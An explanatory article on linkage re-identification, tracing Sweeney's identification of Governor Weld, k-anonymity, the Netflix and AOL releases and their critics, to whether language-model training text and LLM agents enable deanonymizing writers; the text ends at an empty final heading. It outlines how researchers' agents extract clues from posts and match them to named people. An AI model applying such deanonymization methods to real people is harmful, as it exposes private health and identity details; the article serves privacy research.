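# Linkage re-identification from hospital records to language-model training text

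## What linkage is and why it bears on training text

Linkage matches a record that has no name to a source that does, using details that both contain. A match that attaches the correct name re-identifies the record. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney used linkage to trace medical records without names back to patients, including William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) estimated that birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code likely single out 87 percent of the US population. Even a critical paper, *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (Barth-Jones, 2012), credits the Weld case with a profound impact on US health privacy rules.

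Language models learn from text, which isn't organized into columns for details such as ZIP code. People wrote much of that text, often about themselves or people they know, and developers remove some of the personal details before training. Researchers disagree about how far Sweeney's results apply to the remaining text, partly because people use "anonymous" and "de-identified" as if they meant the same thing.

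### A hospital table and a voter list

Imagine a hospital that gives researchers the table below, after deleting names, street addresses and patient numbers. The people and ZIP codes are fictitious.

| Row | ZIP code | Birth date | Sex | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 00017 | 4 March 1951 | F | Breast cancer |
| B | 00017 | 19 June 1968 | M | Depression |
| C | 00018 | 2 October 2009 | F | Asthma |

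Anyone can buy the local voter list, which includes these entries:

| Name | ZIP code | Birth date | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth Alder | 00017 | 4 March 1951 | F |
| Peter Crane | 00017 | 19 June 1968 | M |
| David Moss | 00017 | 19 June 1968 | M |
| Helen Voss | 00018 | 30 January 1974 | F |

Row A matches only one voter on all three details, so anyone with both tables has good reason to think that Ruth Alder has breast cancer. Row B matches both Peter Crane and David Moss, so an attacker has only an even chance of picking the right one. Row C matches no one, because the girl is too young to vote. The US health department, HHS, uses a patient like her in a worked example in its guidance on de-identifying health records.

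The match for row A also has a weakness. The voter list serves here as a population register, a list of named people used to check a match. If another woman born on 4 March 1951 lives in the same ZIP code and never registered to vote, the record could be hers. This is Barth-Jones's main objection to the 1990s record. IAPP (2012), the privacy professionals' association, reported the objection under the phrase "the myth of the perfect population register".

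Linkage therefore has four requirements:

1. a de-identified release, such as the hospital table;
2. a source with names, such as the voter list;
3. details common to both;
4. a combination of those details that fits one person.

HHS assumes the data has been released and lists the other three as conditions, adding that a distinguishing record alone is not enough to compromise anyone's privacy. The risk depends largely on what other data is available. Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. HHS notes that North Carolina's voter registry is free while Wisconsin's costs more than $15,000, so the same hospital table may be riskier in North Carolina than in Wisconsin.

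Whether a detail also appears in a source that names people matters just as much as whether it is unique. A series of blood pressure readings may be unique to one patient, but few people have access to a source that pairs such readings with names. Birth dates are far more useful to an attacker because they never change and appear in many public records.

Sweeney's Cambridge example shows why sex, ZIP code and birth date together can single out so many people. Two sexes, five ZIP codes and 365 birthdays in each of 100 years give 2 × 5 × 365 × 100 = 365,000 possible combinations, more than six for each of the 54,805 voters on the list. Sweeney (1997), in *Weaving Technology and Policy Together to Maintain Confidentiality*, found that birth date alone singled out 12 percent of those voters, birth date and sex 29 percent, and birth date and five-digit ZIP code 69 percent.

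### De-identified is weaker than anonymous

Sweeney's 2000 paper gives informal but still useful definitions. A direct identifier, which she calls an "explicit identifier", is a detail or set of details, such as a name with an address or phone number, that anyone could use to contact the person without further information. A quasi-identifier is a set of details that "in combination associates uniquely or almost uniquely" to someone. ZIP code, birth date and sex form a quasi-identifier in the hospital table, though each alone would rarely identify anyone.

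Data are de-identified once someone has removed the direct identifiers, generalized them or replaced them with made-up ones. Anonymity is a harder test, which concerns the result rather than the procedure. Data are anonymous only if nobody can manipulate or link them "to confidently identify" their subject. The hospital table is de-identified, but row A shows that it isn't anonymous. Sweeney's 1997 definition lacked the word "confidently", and without it, it would be harder to say whether a coin toss like the one for row B counts as identification.

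Anonymity also depends on who reads the data. Sweeney's 1997 example is a list of HIV test results with only dates and random sample numbers. Most readers cannot tell whose results they are, but a nurse who remembers who came in second that day can find that person's result. The organisation releasing the list usually cannot know what its readers remember or what other files they hold.

The standard remedy for tables is k-anonymity, which requires every record to share its quasi-identifier values with at least k−1 others. With k = 5, for example, every group of matching records has at least five members. Data holders usually achieve this by making details less specific. Sweeney reported in 1997 that in a file on roughly 135,000 Massachusetts state employees and their families, an average of three people shared a birth date and sex. Replacing the full birth date with the birth year raised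 the average to 1,125. Some groups can still contain only one person even when the average is high, so k-anonymity sets a minimum size for every group.

### What is in training text

A pretraining corpus is the body of text from which a language model first learns. It typically contains 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens, which are roughly chunks of words, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Developers of most models start with Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of more than 300 billion web pages, and filter it before use.

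Developers usually keep the details of their training corpora private, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, but a few open projects release everything. Dolma, the corpus described in *OLMo* (2024), contains 3.7 billion web pages and 377 million documents from the discussion site Reddit. The corpus for a later model in the same series, described in *Olmo 3* (2025), draws on web pages, code, encyclopedia articles and a pool of 108 million academic PDFs. Commercial developers describe their data more generally. In *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, OpenAI lists public web pages, forums, blogs and posts, and acknowledges that the training data "may incidentally include personal information".

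Chat logs are another source of training text. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of six large US developers in force in May 2025 and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. Those chats can include health details and uploaded files. Practices vary between developers and change over time. According to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, the company limits its use of customers' chats to those from people who send feedback or otherwise allow it.

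Health information gets into general corpora partly because patients write about it. When *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) traced documents containing "abx", a clinical shorthand for antibiotics, 60 of 99 came from patient forums. Some specialised models are trained directly on hospital notes. *A large language model for electronic health records* presents GatorTron, which was trained on 290 million de-identified notes on about 2.5 million patients of the University of Florida's health system. A later model, GatorTronGPT, was trained on 82 billion words of clinical text and 195 billion words of general English, according to *A study of generative large language model for medical research and healthcare*. These clinical collections are the closest modern equivalents of the files Sweeney worked with, though their sensitive information is in prose.

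Scrubbing means finding personal details in text and removing or replacing them. Sweeney was already working on it in 1997, and she gave an example of text that it could not anonymize. The text is a four-sentence history of a girl who was sexually assaulted at two, set fire to her home at three, saw her parents divorce at four and went into foster care at five after stabbing a nursery school teacher. It contains no name, date or place to scrub, but probably only one child has that exact history.

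Under the four requirements, the girl's story is a de-identified release with a combination that fits one person. Re-identifying her would also require a source with names that contains the same events, which a local newspaper might supply. Sweeney has since said in Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards* that any unique combination found in both a de-identified and an identified dataset can link the two, and that it "does not have to be demographics".

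### Agents, precision and recall

Finding that newspaper used to require a person with time to search. An agent, which is a language model that can search and take several steps by itself toward a goal, can now do much of the same work. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a description of someone, compiled from that person's online posts, and instructed it to identify them. The agent searched the web, compared candidates against the description, and either gave a name or abstained. Nobody had to line up columns of data first, because an agent can work from details in ordinary text. If a post mentions running the only bakery on an island, for example, the agent can search for that bakery.

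Two numbers describe how well such an attack does. Precision is the share of its guesses that are correct, and recall is the share of people in the test whom it names correctly. Suppose a test covers 100 people whose identities the researchers know. The attack guesses names for 40 of them, gets 30 right, and abstains on the other 60. Its precision is 30/40, or 75 percent, and its recall is 30/100, or 30 percent. If the attacker keeps only the ten most confident guesses, and all ten are right, precision rises to 100 percent and recall falls to 10 percent.

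Precision is closer than recall to Sweeney's "confidently", because it measures how often the names an attacker produces are correct. An attack with low recall can still expose many people. On a site with a million users, an attack with 1 percent recall names 10,000 people correctly.

### Three questions about text and models

Discussions of privacy and language models often run together three questions that need different evidence.

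Tying a scrubbed document in a corpus to a person is the closest case to what Sweeney did. The attacker gets the document from inside the developer or, if the corpus is open, as Dolma is, by downloading it. All four requirements apply. Unlike with hospital tables, the person at risk may be the writer or a relative or patient the writer describes.

An attacker who sees only a trained model's output can't identify anyone from the training text unless the model has memorised some of that text, meaning it can reproduce it. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's responses may sometimes include personal information about people whose details appear many times on the public internet. If the output includes a correct name, the person is already identified and no linkage is needed. If it contains only a quasi-identifier, the attacker can try to link that to a person, but the model may have invented the details,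 in which case they may describe nobody.

A model can sometimes name the author of a text it has never seen. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) gave models a single piece of writing with no web access, tools or list of candidates, and the strongest models could often name the writer. They relied on parametric knowledge, which is what a model knows from training alone. In effect, the text is linked to the author's other writing, which carries the author's name and which the model absorbed during training. The paper points out that deleting this other writing from the web does not remove it from existing models.

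The answer to one of these questions may not predict the answers to the others. A developer might scrub a forum archive so well that no agent could trace any post to its author, and still release a model that can match new writing to a regular poster by its style. And even if a model never repeats its training text, that doesn't protect people from someone who has a copy of the corpus.

There are three main views of what Sweeney's precedent means for training text. The first is that it applies, because combinations of ordinary details identify people in sentences as they do in columns of data. Lermen and colleagues argue on this basis that unstructured text "deserves similar reconsideration". The second is that the precedent was overstated. Barth-Jones takes this view, as does the Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices*, which calls Sweeney's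 work important but not an indictment of de-identification. The third is that free text is a different problem because it has no fixed set of fields to count or coarsen, so neither the percentages from the 1990s nor remedies like k-anonymity transfer to it easily.

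## The case that the 1990s record carries over

People who think the precedent applies to training text see the Massachusetts case as one example of how a few ordinary details, taken together, often fit only one person. They see hospital tables as simply the first place a researcher showed this. They cite work from 1997 to 2008 that moved from birth dates to film ratings and search queries, and a recent claim that language models can now identify people from prose, as earlier attackers did from tables.

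### The governor's medical record

The Group Insurance Commission (GIC) bought health insurance for Massachusetts state employees. *k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) reports that GIC collected nearly a hundred fields of data on each medical encounter for the employees and their families. GIC removed names and other direct identifiers but kept ZIP code, birth date and sex. It believed the result was anonymous, gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry. The law professor Paul Ohm adds in *Broken Promises of Privacy* (2010) that Weld, as governor, publicly assured people that deleting the identifiers had protected patients' privacy.

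Sweeney knew that Weld lived in Cambridge, so she looked for him on the city's voter list, which she had bought on two diskettes. It gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex. Three details were enough to isolate him:

1. Six voters shared Weld's birth date.
2. Three of the six were men.
3. Of those three, only Weld lived in his ZIP code.

Sweeney concluded that the hospital record with the governor's birth date, sex and ZIP code was his, as were the diagnoses and prescriptions in it. According to Ohm, she sent the records to the governor's office.

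Weld was harder to identify by birth date than most voters. The list had 54,805 names and about 36,500 possible birth dates, an average of 1.5 voters per date, and he shared his with five others. Adding two much less specific details, his sex and ZIP code, was still enough to single him out.

All three counts come from the voter list, so Barth-Jones's objection about unregistered residents applies to them. Ohm blurs the difference between voters and residents by describing Cambridge as a city of 54,000 residents, a number very close to Sweeney's count of voters.

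### How many people are like Weld

The Cambridge figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose each voter falls at random into one of the 365,000 possible combinations of sex, ZIP code and birth date. The chance that none of the other 54,804 voters lands in the same combination as a given voter is

(1 − 1/365,000)^54,804 ≈ 0.86,

so about 86 percent of the voters, or 47,000 people, would be unique.

Real voters bunch together in some ages and neighbourhoods, which makes this estimate too high. The counts that Sweeney published in 1997 from the same list show by how much:

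| Details | Possible combinations | Unique under an even spread | Unique on the actual list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 36,500 | 22% | 12% |
| Birth date and sex | 73,000 | 47% | 29% |
| Birth date and ZIP code | 182,500 | 74% | 69% |
| Birth date, sex and ZIP code | 365,000 | 86% | not reported |

The gap narrows as the details become more specific. Birth date and ZIP code uniquely identified 69 percent. Adding sex can only raise that share, so the share for all three details probably lies between 69 and 86 percent. Birth date with the full nine-digit postal code uniquely identified 97 percent.

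In her 2000 study, Sweeney extended the question to the whole country with 1990 census data. The census tables don't give birth dates, so she worked with eight age bands in each ZIP code. For each band, she compared the number of residents with the number of possible combinations of sex and birth date. For example, the band from 19 to 24 has 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380 combinations. She counted all of a ZIP code's residents in that band as likely unique if there were 4,380 or fewer, and none of them if there were more.

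ZIP code 11794, home of a state university campus on Long Island, had 5,418 residents, of whom 4,666 were between 19 and 24. Because there are only 4,380 possible combinations of birth date and sex in that age range, the method counted none of those 4,666 as unique. In ZIP code 10475, also in New York, 37,077 people were spread evenly enough across the age bands that the method counted all of them as unique. Nationwide, it counted 87.1 percent as unique, or 216 million of 248 million people. With town in place of ZIP code, the figure was 53 percent in the study's abstract and 58.4 percent in its results table. With county, it was 18.1 percent.

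The all-or-nothing rule is crude. Sweeney based it on the pigeonhole principle, which guarantees that some people share a combination when people outnumber combinations, but not that everyone has a different one otherwise. If 4,380 people fell at random into 4,380 combinations, only about 37 percent would have one to themselves, but the rule would count all of them as unique. The rule undercounts on the university campus, where about a third of the students would probably be unique but it counts none.

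Philippe Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, used a finer method. He took the number of people of each sex and year of age in every ZIP code from the 2000 census tables, and assumed that births fall evenly across the year. If n people share a sex, birth year and ZIP code, the expected number with a birthday no one else in the group shares is n × (364/365)^(n−1). For people under 50, the median group has 200 members. In a group of that size, about 116 people, or 58 percent, would be unique to an attacker who also knew their day and month of birth.

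| Details, in addition to sex | Sweeney, 1990 census | Golle, 2000 census |
|---|---|---|
| ZIP code, full birth date | 87.1% | 63.3% |
| ZIP code, month and year of birth | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| ZIP code, year of birth | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| County, full birth date | 18.1% | 14.8% |

Golle also recalculated the top figure for 1990 and got 61 percent, so population change doesn't explain the difference. He lacked the details of Sweeney's method and could only guess at the cause, suggesting that the 1990 ZIP code tables grouped ages too coarsely. Sweeney's rule alone would produce this kind of gap, because it overcounts where groups are small and undercounts where they are large. Her figures are indeed higher than Golle's for full birth dates and lower for less precise ones.

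The lower figure still includes most Americans, and many of the rest share their details with only a few other people. Golle found that only 14.8 percent of people were unique by county, sex and full birth date, but 43.6 percent were in groups of five or fewer. An attacker who has narrowed a record to five names can often identify the right person with one more fact.

The same table also shows that replacing the full birth date with the year cuts the share of people who are unique from most of the population to a fraction of one percent. Data holders can therefore remove nearly all of this particular risk from a tabular dataset by coarsening a single column.

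Neither study linked anyone to a name. But Illinois released the full birth date, sex and ZIP code of roughly a million hospital patients a year, and Sweeney estimated that 753,000 of them were likely unique on those details alone. She considered this a minimum because the files contained dozens of other fields that might also help an attacker.

### k-anonymity and what it assumes

The success of coarsening is the idea behind k-anonymity. Suppose the imaginary hospital that treated Ruth Alder wants to release four records with k = 2. It cuts each ZIP code to four digits and each birth date to the year:

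| Row | Original ZIP code and birth date | Released ZIP code and birth year | Sex | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00017, 4 March 1951 | 0001*, 1951 | F | Breast cancer |
| 2 | 00018, 11 July 1951 | 0001*, 1951 | F | Diabetes |
| 3 | 00017, 19 June 1968 | 0001*, 1968 | M | Depression |
| 4 | 00019, 2 May 1968 | 0001*, 1968 | M | Depression |

Ruth Alder, a woman born in 1951, now fits rows 1 and 2 equally well, so the voter list no longer reveals whether she has breast cancer or diabetes. But both men in the table have depression, so anyone who knows that Peter Crane, born in 1968, is in it learns his diagnosis without working out which row is his.

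A deeper problem is that the hospital had to decide which columns to coarsen. Sweeney explicitly assumes that the data holder can recognise every field that also appears in outside sources. If the holder misjudges, people may be easier to identify than the value of k suggests. She did not think an algorithm could fix this and pointed to policies, laws and contracts as a supplement. In *Protecting Privacy when Disclosing Information* (1998), Samarati and Sweeney had already conceded that there are far too many outside sources to foresee every link, naming pharmacy records, survey responses and membership lists among others.

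Sweeney's 2002 paper gives an example of how a data holder can choose the wrong fields to protect. The holder publishes two versions of the same twelve patient records, each satisfying k-anonymity with k = 2. One version blurs some races and ZIP codes, and the other blurs some birth years and sexes. Both keep the exact medical complaint because the holder doesn't see it as a way to identify anyone. Most of the complaints occur only once, so a reader can use them to join the two versions and recover the blurred details. One of the recovered combinations, a white man born in 1964 in ZIP code 02138, fits only one record.

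If an ordinary column such as "painful eye" can serve as the key, it is hard to say which columns can't. Sweeney raised the same difficulty in 1997 with the example of a children's hospital that had one patient over 45. Thousands of people in the city might be that age, but the staff would remember the only one they had treated. Insurance claims or a local census could identify a mother of triplets in maternity records just as easily, even if the records gave neither her age nor her address. Sweeney later said that any unique combination found in both datasets can serve as the key.

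### Film ratings

In October 2006 the film rental company Netflix published 100,480,507 ratings by 480,189 subscribers, about an eighth of its customers, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Each entry had a film, a score from one to five stars, a date and a number in place of the subscriber's name. The data included no birth dates or ZIP codes to coarsen.

Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, tested how much an attacker would have to know about a subscriber to find that person's record. They picked a record from the data, copied out a few ratings, and made the dates imprecise and some of the entries wrong. This stood in for what someone might learn about a colleague's tastes over coffee. Their program then

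1. scored every record by how well it matched these few ratings and dates, with more weight on films that few people had rated;
2. compared the best score with the second best;
3. returned the best record only if it led by more than 1.5 standard deviations, and otherwise reported no match.

With eight ratings, two of which could be completely wrong, and dates accurate to within 14 days, the attacker could single out 99 percent of records. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough to single out 68 percent. Without dates, the attacker could single out 84 percent using eight ratings, six of them correct, if the films were outside the 500 most popular.

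An attacker needs to know only a little about a subscriber to find their record because the data are sparse. Each subscriber has rated a tiny fraction of the available films, and most have no close match among the other 480,000. Mistakes in the attacker's knowledge matter little, since a wrong guess about one film rarely makes a stranger's whole history match.

The third step also guards against a false match when the target's record is missing from the data. When Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted that record and ran the program again, it usually returned no match. An attacker who matches birth date, sex and ZIP code against a voter list gets no such warning if the right person never registered to vote.

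The percentages overstate the practical danger in one respect, because the attacker's knowledge came from the dataset itself. They measure how distinctive the records are, much as the census figures do for people. Narayanan and Shmatikov also tested a real outside source, the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people rate films publicly, often under their own names. The site's terms of service limited them to a few dozen users. Two of those users matched Netflix records, with leads of 28 and 15 standard deviations over the next candidate. The lead was no more than two standard deviations for nearly all the others. Nobody confirmed the two matches, and Narayanan and Shmatikov called the result a proof of concept that could not be used to estimate how many IMDb users an attacker could find.

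Their argument about quasi-identifiers matters more for training text than the two matches do. Nobody can list the quasi-identifiers in film ratings, although Sweeney assumed that a data holder could do this. Whatever an attacker knows about a subscriber becomes an identifier for that subscriber, though it may be useless against anyone else. To achieve k-anonymity, a data holder would have to treat every film as a possible key, and the release would lose most of its content because almost no two histories are alike.

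### Search queries

Two months before the Netflix release, the internet company AOL published twenty million search queries that 650,000 users had typed over three months. These were even closer to training text than the Netflix data because they were people's own words. AOL removed usernames and network addresses, and gave each user a number so that researchers could follow one person's searches over time.

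Two *New York Times* reporters, Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller, identified user 4417749 soon after some bloggers argued that the release had harmed nobody's privacy because no one had tied a name to a number. The user had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, homes sold in a particular subdivision, and several people with the surname Arnold. The reporters found Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, and read part of the list to her. Battelle Media's *NYT Finds An AOL Searcher* (2006) reproduces her reply, "Those are my searches." Arnold often looked up her friends' ailments, and the queries Ohm lists include "numb fingers".

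The reporters found Arnold by reading the queries, inferring where the writer lived and what her family name might be, and then looking for her. They did not need to match columns. Arnold confirmed the identification, which makes it firmer than the two Netflix matches.

Arnold could be identified largely because one user number linked her searches. Thousands of people might have searched for landscapers in Lilburn, but very few would have made all the searches recorded under that number over three months. The comparison with a pretraining corpus therefore depends on how much of one person's writing stays together in the corpus. A long forum post or a memoir resembles Arnold's search history more than a single product review does.

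Two features weaken the AOL case as a precedent. First, the release contained Arnold's surname, because AOL had cleaned the account details but not the queries. A program that removed surnames and place names would have taken away the reporters' best clues. Second, the case provides no success rate. Two people reading by hand found one user among 650,000, but it is unknown how many others they could have found.

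### From three failures to a general rule

Privacy laws in the United States and Europe relaxed their requirements for data without identifiers. Ohm used the Weld, Netflix and AOL cases to argue that these laws were wrong to treat identifiers as a fixed set of fields. In all three cases, he argued, people had left "data fingerprints" (combinations of values that nobody else in the data shared) in fields that no regulator would have thought to list. His best-known conclusion is that "Data can be either useful or perfectly anonymous but never both."

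Ohm also argued that the danger grows with time, because each successful link adds to what attackers know and makes the next one easier. Narayanan and Shmatikov give the example of a subscriber, Alice, whose viewing history has become public. If she opens a new account elsewhere under a false name and discusses the films she rated, an attacker can use that history to identify her. People also keep publishing more about themselves, and a data holder can't recall copies that others already have, so a release that was safe when published may not stay safe.

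Critics replied that Ohm had collected examples of careless work. Deven McGraw, then a US health department official, similarly said in Health Data Management that few known cases of re-identification involved data de-identified to the federal standard. Ohm answered that AOL and Netflix employed capable people who had thought about privacy, so thousands of ordinary companies were probably doing worse. That is a good reason to expect many mistakes, but it doesn't show that careful de-identification fails.

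Safe Harbor, one way to meet the federal standard, requires removing 18 types of identifier. Sweeney says its designers meant it to block her own demographic linkage, and that the only test of it she had seen tried only that linkage. If so, a good result shows that the rule stops the attack of the 1990s, but gives little evidence of whether it stops the kind that identified Thelma Arnold.

Ohm also gave two reasons why few cases are published: researchers can only test data they can get, and people who re-identify records privately have every reason to keep quiet. The known cases are therefore a minimum. Nobody knows how much higher the true number is, so the argument is weak support for either alarm or comfort.

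He criticized what he called "release-and-forget", where a data holder removes some fields, hands over the rest and keeps no control of it. He didn't claim that every protective technique fails. An open pretraining corpus that anyone can download is a clear case of release-and-forget.

### What language models add

For years after these attacks, most people who wrote under pseudonyms stayed anonymous. Lermen and colleagues attribute this to the effort required to identify them. An attacker needed either data in matching columns, as in the Netflix attack, or a skilled investigator with hours to spend, and few targets justified that time. Lermen and colleagues call the resulting protection "practical obscurity" and argue that language models have ended it.

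Their attack follows the Netflix design closely. A model reads someone's posts and extracts small facts, such as that the writer lives in Texas or never capitalizes sentences. A program then searches a large set of candidates for people with similar facts, as Narayanan and Shmatikov's program did with ratings. Next, a model compares the leading candidates. The attack gives a name only if confidence in the match passes a threshold, and otherwise abstains. The Netflix attack used the gap of 1.5 standard deviations for the same purpose.

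On this account, a model can work from the same clues a good investigator would notice, but it reduces the labour enough to make linkage practical on a large scale. This is the most important step in the case for the precedent, because it means that free text was always open to linkage and only the labour involved kept it safe. Lermen and colleagues tested the attack on online profiles, where a single account often holds years of posts, so their results apply most directly to corpora in which text is still grouped by author.

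Earlier researchers had concluded that the only effective way to protect detailed records about individuals was not to release them. Lermen and colleagues think people should now consider whether the same is true of text. They acknowledge that withholding text would be a loss, because it is what makes online communities worth having.

### The argument in premises

Applied to a pretraining corpus, the argument has five premises:

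1. A few ordinary details, none of which identifies anyone alone, often fit only one person. The census studies and the Netflix test support this for demographics and film ratings. For prose it fails if most documents contain too few details about any one person.
2. Many documents still contain such a combination after scrubbing. This fails if scrubbing removes telling circumstances as well as names and addresses.
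3. For many of the people concerned, a source with names contains the same details, and an attacker can reach it. This fails if the details were never recorded anywhere else, or only in places closed to outsiders.
4. A language model can extract the details and find the match cheaply, with high enough precision that an attacker can trust the names. This fails if the model often settles on a similar person when the right one is missing from its sources.
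5. Nobody can list in advance all the details that might serve, so removing a fixed list of them won't reliably prevent a match. This fails if a small number of detail types, such as places, dates and employers, turn out to do nearly all the work.

If all five hold, a corpus without direct identifiers is de-identified but not anonymous, and its developer can't make it anonymous by deleting more kinds of identifier. This is true even if most people in the corpus are safe, because under Sweeney's definition a corpus isn't anonymous for anyone an attacker can confidently identify.

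If an attacker has only the trained model, the argument needs a sixth premise, that the model reproduces enough true details about one person to make a match possible, either in one output or in several that the attacker can link. The cases from Weld to Netflix provide no evidence for or against this premise, because the attacker had the data in each case.

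## The case that the 1990s record was overstated

Daniel Barth-Jones, an HIV epidemiologist at Columbia University, agrees with Sweeney that birth date, sex and ZIP code together put too many people at risk, but he disputes how much the Weld case proved. In his 2012 paper, he argues that the voter list could not have identified the governor with any certainty. He thinks Weld was identifiable because his illness was in the news, which is true of few other patients.

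### Who was missing from the voter list

The Cambridge list had 54,805 names. Barth-Jones estimated the city's population at the time as 99,435, by interpolating between the census counts of 95,802 in 1990 and 101,391 in 2000, so the list covered 55 percent of residents. About 13,000 of the residents missing from the list were children, but some 31,000 were adults, or 35 percent of the voting-age population.

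The hospital record matched to Weld could have belonged to a man who had never registered to vote. To rule that out, an attacker would have had to find every man of about 50 among the ZIP code's 35,000 residents and check his birth date.

Barth-Jones put a number on this doubt. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in Weld's ZIP code. By Golle's method, the chance that none of the other 173 shared Weld's birthday is

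(364/365)^173 ≈ 0.62.

With 150 men, about the lowest number he considered plausible, the chance rises to 66 percent. He concluded that the match with the voter list had at best a two-thirds chance of being correct.

The voter list alone left a smaller chance of error than Barth-Jones calculated. The 173 men include those on the list, and Sweeney had established that no other man on it shared Weld's birthday, so only unregistered men could still cause a mistake. If 35 percent of the 173 were unregistered, as in Cambridge as a whole, there were about 61 of them, and the chance that none shared Weld's birthday is (364/365)^61, or about 85 percent. Even if one did, the record might still be Weld's.

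### A collapse on television

On 18 May 1996, Weld collapsed on stage at Bentley College, where he was about to give the graduation address. Local television stations showed the video repeatedly. Newspapers named the hospital and reported that doctors had given him an electrocardiogram, a chest X-ray and a stress test, diagnosed influenza and discharged him the next day. Anyone with the insurance file could have looked for a man with that admission date, those tests and that diagnosis, which is why Barth-Jones calls the voter list "superfluous".

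The news coverage also made the match more certain. Identifying an unnamed record means ruling out everyone else in the city, but someone who already knows that Weld is in the file only has to rule out the other people in it. If just one record in the file has his birth date, sex and ZIP code, and the file is accurate, that record is his, no matter how many unregistered men share those details.

Barth-Jones argues that attackers rarely have this advantage, because they don't know whether a randomly chosen person is a state employee or has recently been in hospital. Weld was also easier to single out than many of his neighbours. His ZIP code, close to Harvard, had about a thousand 20-year-old men, and only about 6 percent of them would have shared a birthday with none of the others. His case is a poor guide to the average patient's risk of re-identification, but a better guide to the risk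 for patients whose hospital stay other people know about.

### The myth of the perfect population register

Barth-Jones sees the Cambridge voter list as one example of the myth that population registers are complete. A person missing from a register can't be found through it. Any match to a listed person with the same details is also doubtful, because the record could belong to the missing person.

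Every practical register has such gaps. About 29 percent of voting-age Americans were not registered to vote when Barth-Jones wrote. People also move without updating their address, and clerks mistype dates. Building a complete register would cost too much, so researchers who estimate risk usually assume that one exists. Barth-Jones considers this assumption reasonable caution, as long as readers understand that the results are upper limits on the risk.

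When HHS proposed its health privacy rule in 1999, it cited Sweeney's work as showing that 97 percent of people in Cambridge whose data included a birth date and nine-digit ZIP code could be identified "with certainty". But the 97 percent was a share of the voters on the list. Barth-Jones estimated that about 45,000 Cambridge adults were unique on the combination used to identify Weld, and that 29,000 of them, equal to 29 percent of the city's residents, were also registered to vote. An attacker could have re-identified only those who were in the hospital file as well.

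Sweeney's laboratory later overstated the risk on a public website that told visitors how identifiable they were. *Press and Reporting Considerations for Recent Re-Identification Demonstration Attacks* (Barth-Jones, 2013) explains that the site labeled people "easily identifiable" even if they shared their sex, birth year and ZIP code with 728 others. In a group that large, only 13.6 percent would have a birthday that no one else in the group shared. By the website's method, 98.4 percent of Americans were unique in the 2010 census, but the correct figure was 62.3 percent, close to what Golle had found for the two previous censuses.

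The register objection weakens as an attacker learns more. Suppose an attacker searching Weld's ZIP code knows one more fact about him, which is true of one man in ten. The chance that none of the other 173 men fits all the details rises from 62 to 95 percent, even without a voter list. Evans, in *anonymous until it isnt*, describes a 2019 study by Luc Rocher and two colleagues, who used a statistical model to estimate that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98 percent of Americans. But a voter list doesn't include all 15, so the attacker would need another source that gives them alongside a name.

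### Few attacks, mostly on weakly protected data

*A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) screened about 1,500 articles for attacks that had actually re-identified people and found 14, six of which involved health data. Researchers had carried out 11 of the 14 as demonstrations. One might expect many more documented cases if re-identification were as easy as retellings of the Weld story suggest.

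The attacks in the review re-identified 26 percent of records on average, and those on health data 34 percent. These averages are a poor guide to the typical risk because the 95 percent confidence interval for health data runs from 0 to 74 percent, and no attack on a large database had a high success rate. The studies also had different aims. Sweeney, for example, was looking for only one man, but the review counts the Weld case as one success in 135,000 records.

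Only two of the attacks used data that met a recognised standard for de-identification. One was a test that HHS commissioned on hospital records prepared under Safe Harbor. Slides published by NCVHS (2016), a committee that advises HHS, give the numbers at each step:

1. The hospital file covered 15,000 Hispanic patients, of whom 216 had a distinct combination of sex, age and three-digit ZIP code.
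2. The testers obtained 30,000 records from the marketing company InfoUSA, of which 84 were distinct on the same details.
3. Twenty patients matched someone in the marketing data.
4. Two of the 20 matches were correct.

Two patients in 15,000 is a success rate of 0.013 percent. The 18 wrong matches matter more for Barth-Jones's argument, because they mean that only 10 percent of the attack's matches were correct. The hospital system could check the names, but a real attacker would usually have had no way to tell which two were correct. *Rate of correct verification from suspected matches*, a table in the journal *Trials*, gives similar results for a test on the UK Labour Force Survey. Six of 50 suspected matches proved correct when the testers used information from the web, and 14 of 50 when they used commercial data.

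El Emam and colleagues called the evidence insufficient to judge whether de-identification works, since it included only one attack on health data de-identified to a standard, and unpublished attacks could have moved the average in either direction. They also had a professional interest in the question. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015), in *Correction*, disclosed that El Emam had founded Privacy Analytics, the company behind a risk assessment tool that the Future of Privacy Forum recommends. All four authors did consulting work on de-identification.

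The Future of Privacy Forum describes the Weld, AOL and Netflix data as "barely or very poorly de-identified". It recommends very strong de-identification for public data, because anyone who downloads a public file can study it indefinitely and combine it with other data. It accepts weaker methods when an organisation restricts access, limits how long users can study the data and what they can combine it with, and binds them by contract.

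But organisations that use more advanced methods can also get them wrong. *Saying it's Anonymous Doesn't Make It So* examines four protocols proposed during a court case to protect law school data, none of which gave the protection promised. One used a physically secured room, two were meant to achieve k-anonymity and one used a statistical model.

### What exaggeration costs

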